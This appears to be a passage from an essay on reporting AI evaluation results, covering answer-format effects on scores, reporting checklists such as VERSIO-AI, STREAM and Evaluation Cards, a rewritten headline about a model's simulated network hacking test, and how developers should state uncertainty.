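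Details such as a test's answer format can change how two models compare. In OpenAI's report, its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but not that an easier format might hide progress, though SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

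*Frontier Lag* proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academics who test an existing model on a practical task such as diagnosis. Its items focus on the model and how the researchers ran it. The headline of the paper's invented diagnosis study leaves out "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search". That qualifier is nine words long, so even a short abstract has room for it.

Version 1.2 of VERSIO-AI is still a proposal and was opened to public comment for 60 days. It asks journals to require the checklist and research funders to make grants depend on it. It also asks funders to pay for access to better models, since reporting that a study used an outdated model doesn't give the researchers access to a newer one.

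No published test appears to show that any of these tools improves readers' judgments. STREAM tested whether its criteria were clear by having five people score two reports, but consistent scoring doesn't show that readers understand the risks better.

### One headline rewritten

Euronews' headline about the UK test in December was "OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours", the time of the fastest run. A fuller version fits into 35 words:

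> In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the UK's hardest simulated company network in all 12 completed runs, with safeguards off, no human defenders and extra starting access. The 95% interval for its success rate was 76–100%.

It gives the model, date, denominator, margin of error and main test conditions. It uses "hacked" instead of "broke into" because the setup error let the model start with some access to the network.

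The new version leaves out the time, which matters only to some defenders. It also leaves out the median cost of $168, which belongs in the next sentence because it suggests that many attackers could afford to try. GPT-6 Astra's results and the network's automated defenses can come later in the story. The exact prompts and software belong in the institute's report, where other testers can find them.

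The margin of error covers the luck involved in repeated attempts on this network, but not how often the model would succeed on a different one. A reader could easily miss that distinction, and the headline has no room for an explanation, so it belongs in the story.

Thirty-five words is too long for most headlines, but "OpenAI model cracks UK's toughest hacking test with safeguards off" has ten, the same as the original. It replaces the fastest time with the condition readers are most likely to misunderstand.

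A rewrite can't recover some details if the evaluator never recorded them. *Evaluation Cards* reproduces a record from April 18, 2026, in which the company Writer tested the model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. The record gives the score to 16 decimal places, but has no margin of error and leaves the generation settings blank. The score is 167 correct answers out of 198, or 84%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. A writer can add the number of questions and the margin of error, but can only report that the settings are missing.

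Even the added context can mislead. The benchmark description attached to this record lists 448 questions for GPQA, which is the size of the full set, not the Diamond subset. Someone who used 448 would calculate a margin of error of 3.4 points instead of 5.1.

### Objections

Many people won't read long caveats, so caveats should be short, and the most important one should go in the sentence that people will copy. The health studies found no clear loss of coverage from including caveats, so writers have little reason to remove them altogether. The BBC's range took only four words, and readers noticed it. STREAM's 28 criteria are meant for the full report, while a news story needs only the few details that could change what its readers do.

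Another objection is that people can fill in a checklist without thinking. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, it can ask whether someone independently reviewed a test's answers, instead of asking developers to describe how they made the test. A specific false answer is also easier to challenge than a vague one.

But a complete form can still describe a bad test. Evaluation Cards warns that developers may present a high documentation score as proof of a good evaluation, so it gives no letter grades or pass marks. STREAM does award points, and publishing only the total creates another headline verdict. STREAM says that it measures the quality of reporting and that nobody should use it to judge whether a model is safe.

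Forms also take time to complete, and Evaluation Cards notes that evaluators have often ignored earlier ones. Automatic collection reduces the work but can copy mistakes, as the GPQA description shows. It is probably most practical for software to fill in settings such as temperature and for people to explain what the test measures and where it might mislead.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers can use uncertainty to excuse bad results. A company could call a worrying safety result "preliminary" while presenting a good score from an equally small test as a breakthrough. Vague caveats make this easier. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Anthropic for writing that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's without explaining why. The critic suspected that Anthropic had got weaker performance out of the model than METR had, but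 allowed that there might be a good reason, and readers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

A developer should have to say what is uncertain, by how much and in which direction. It should also apply the same standard to every result. If 40 questions are too few to prove a model dangerous, they are also too few to prove it safe. STREAM asks developers to say whether they chose their cut-offs before or after seeing the scores. In its example, a test score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous laboratory skill, while 60% or more would call for further testing. A developer that registers this rule with an outside body in advance can't later reinterpret a score of 65% as reassuring.

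None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell an honest doubt from an excuse. Developers also shouldn't treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, because a margin of error that includes a dangerous result can justify precautions like the ones OpenAI took with Astra in August.
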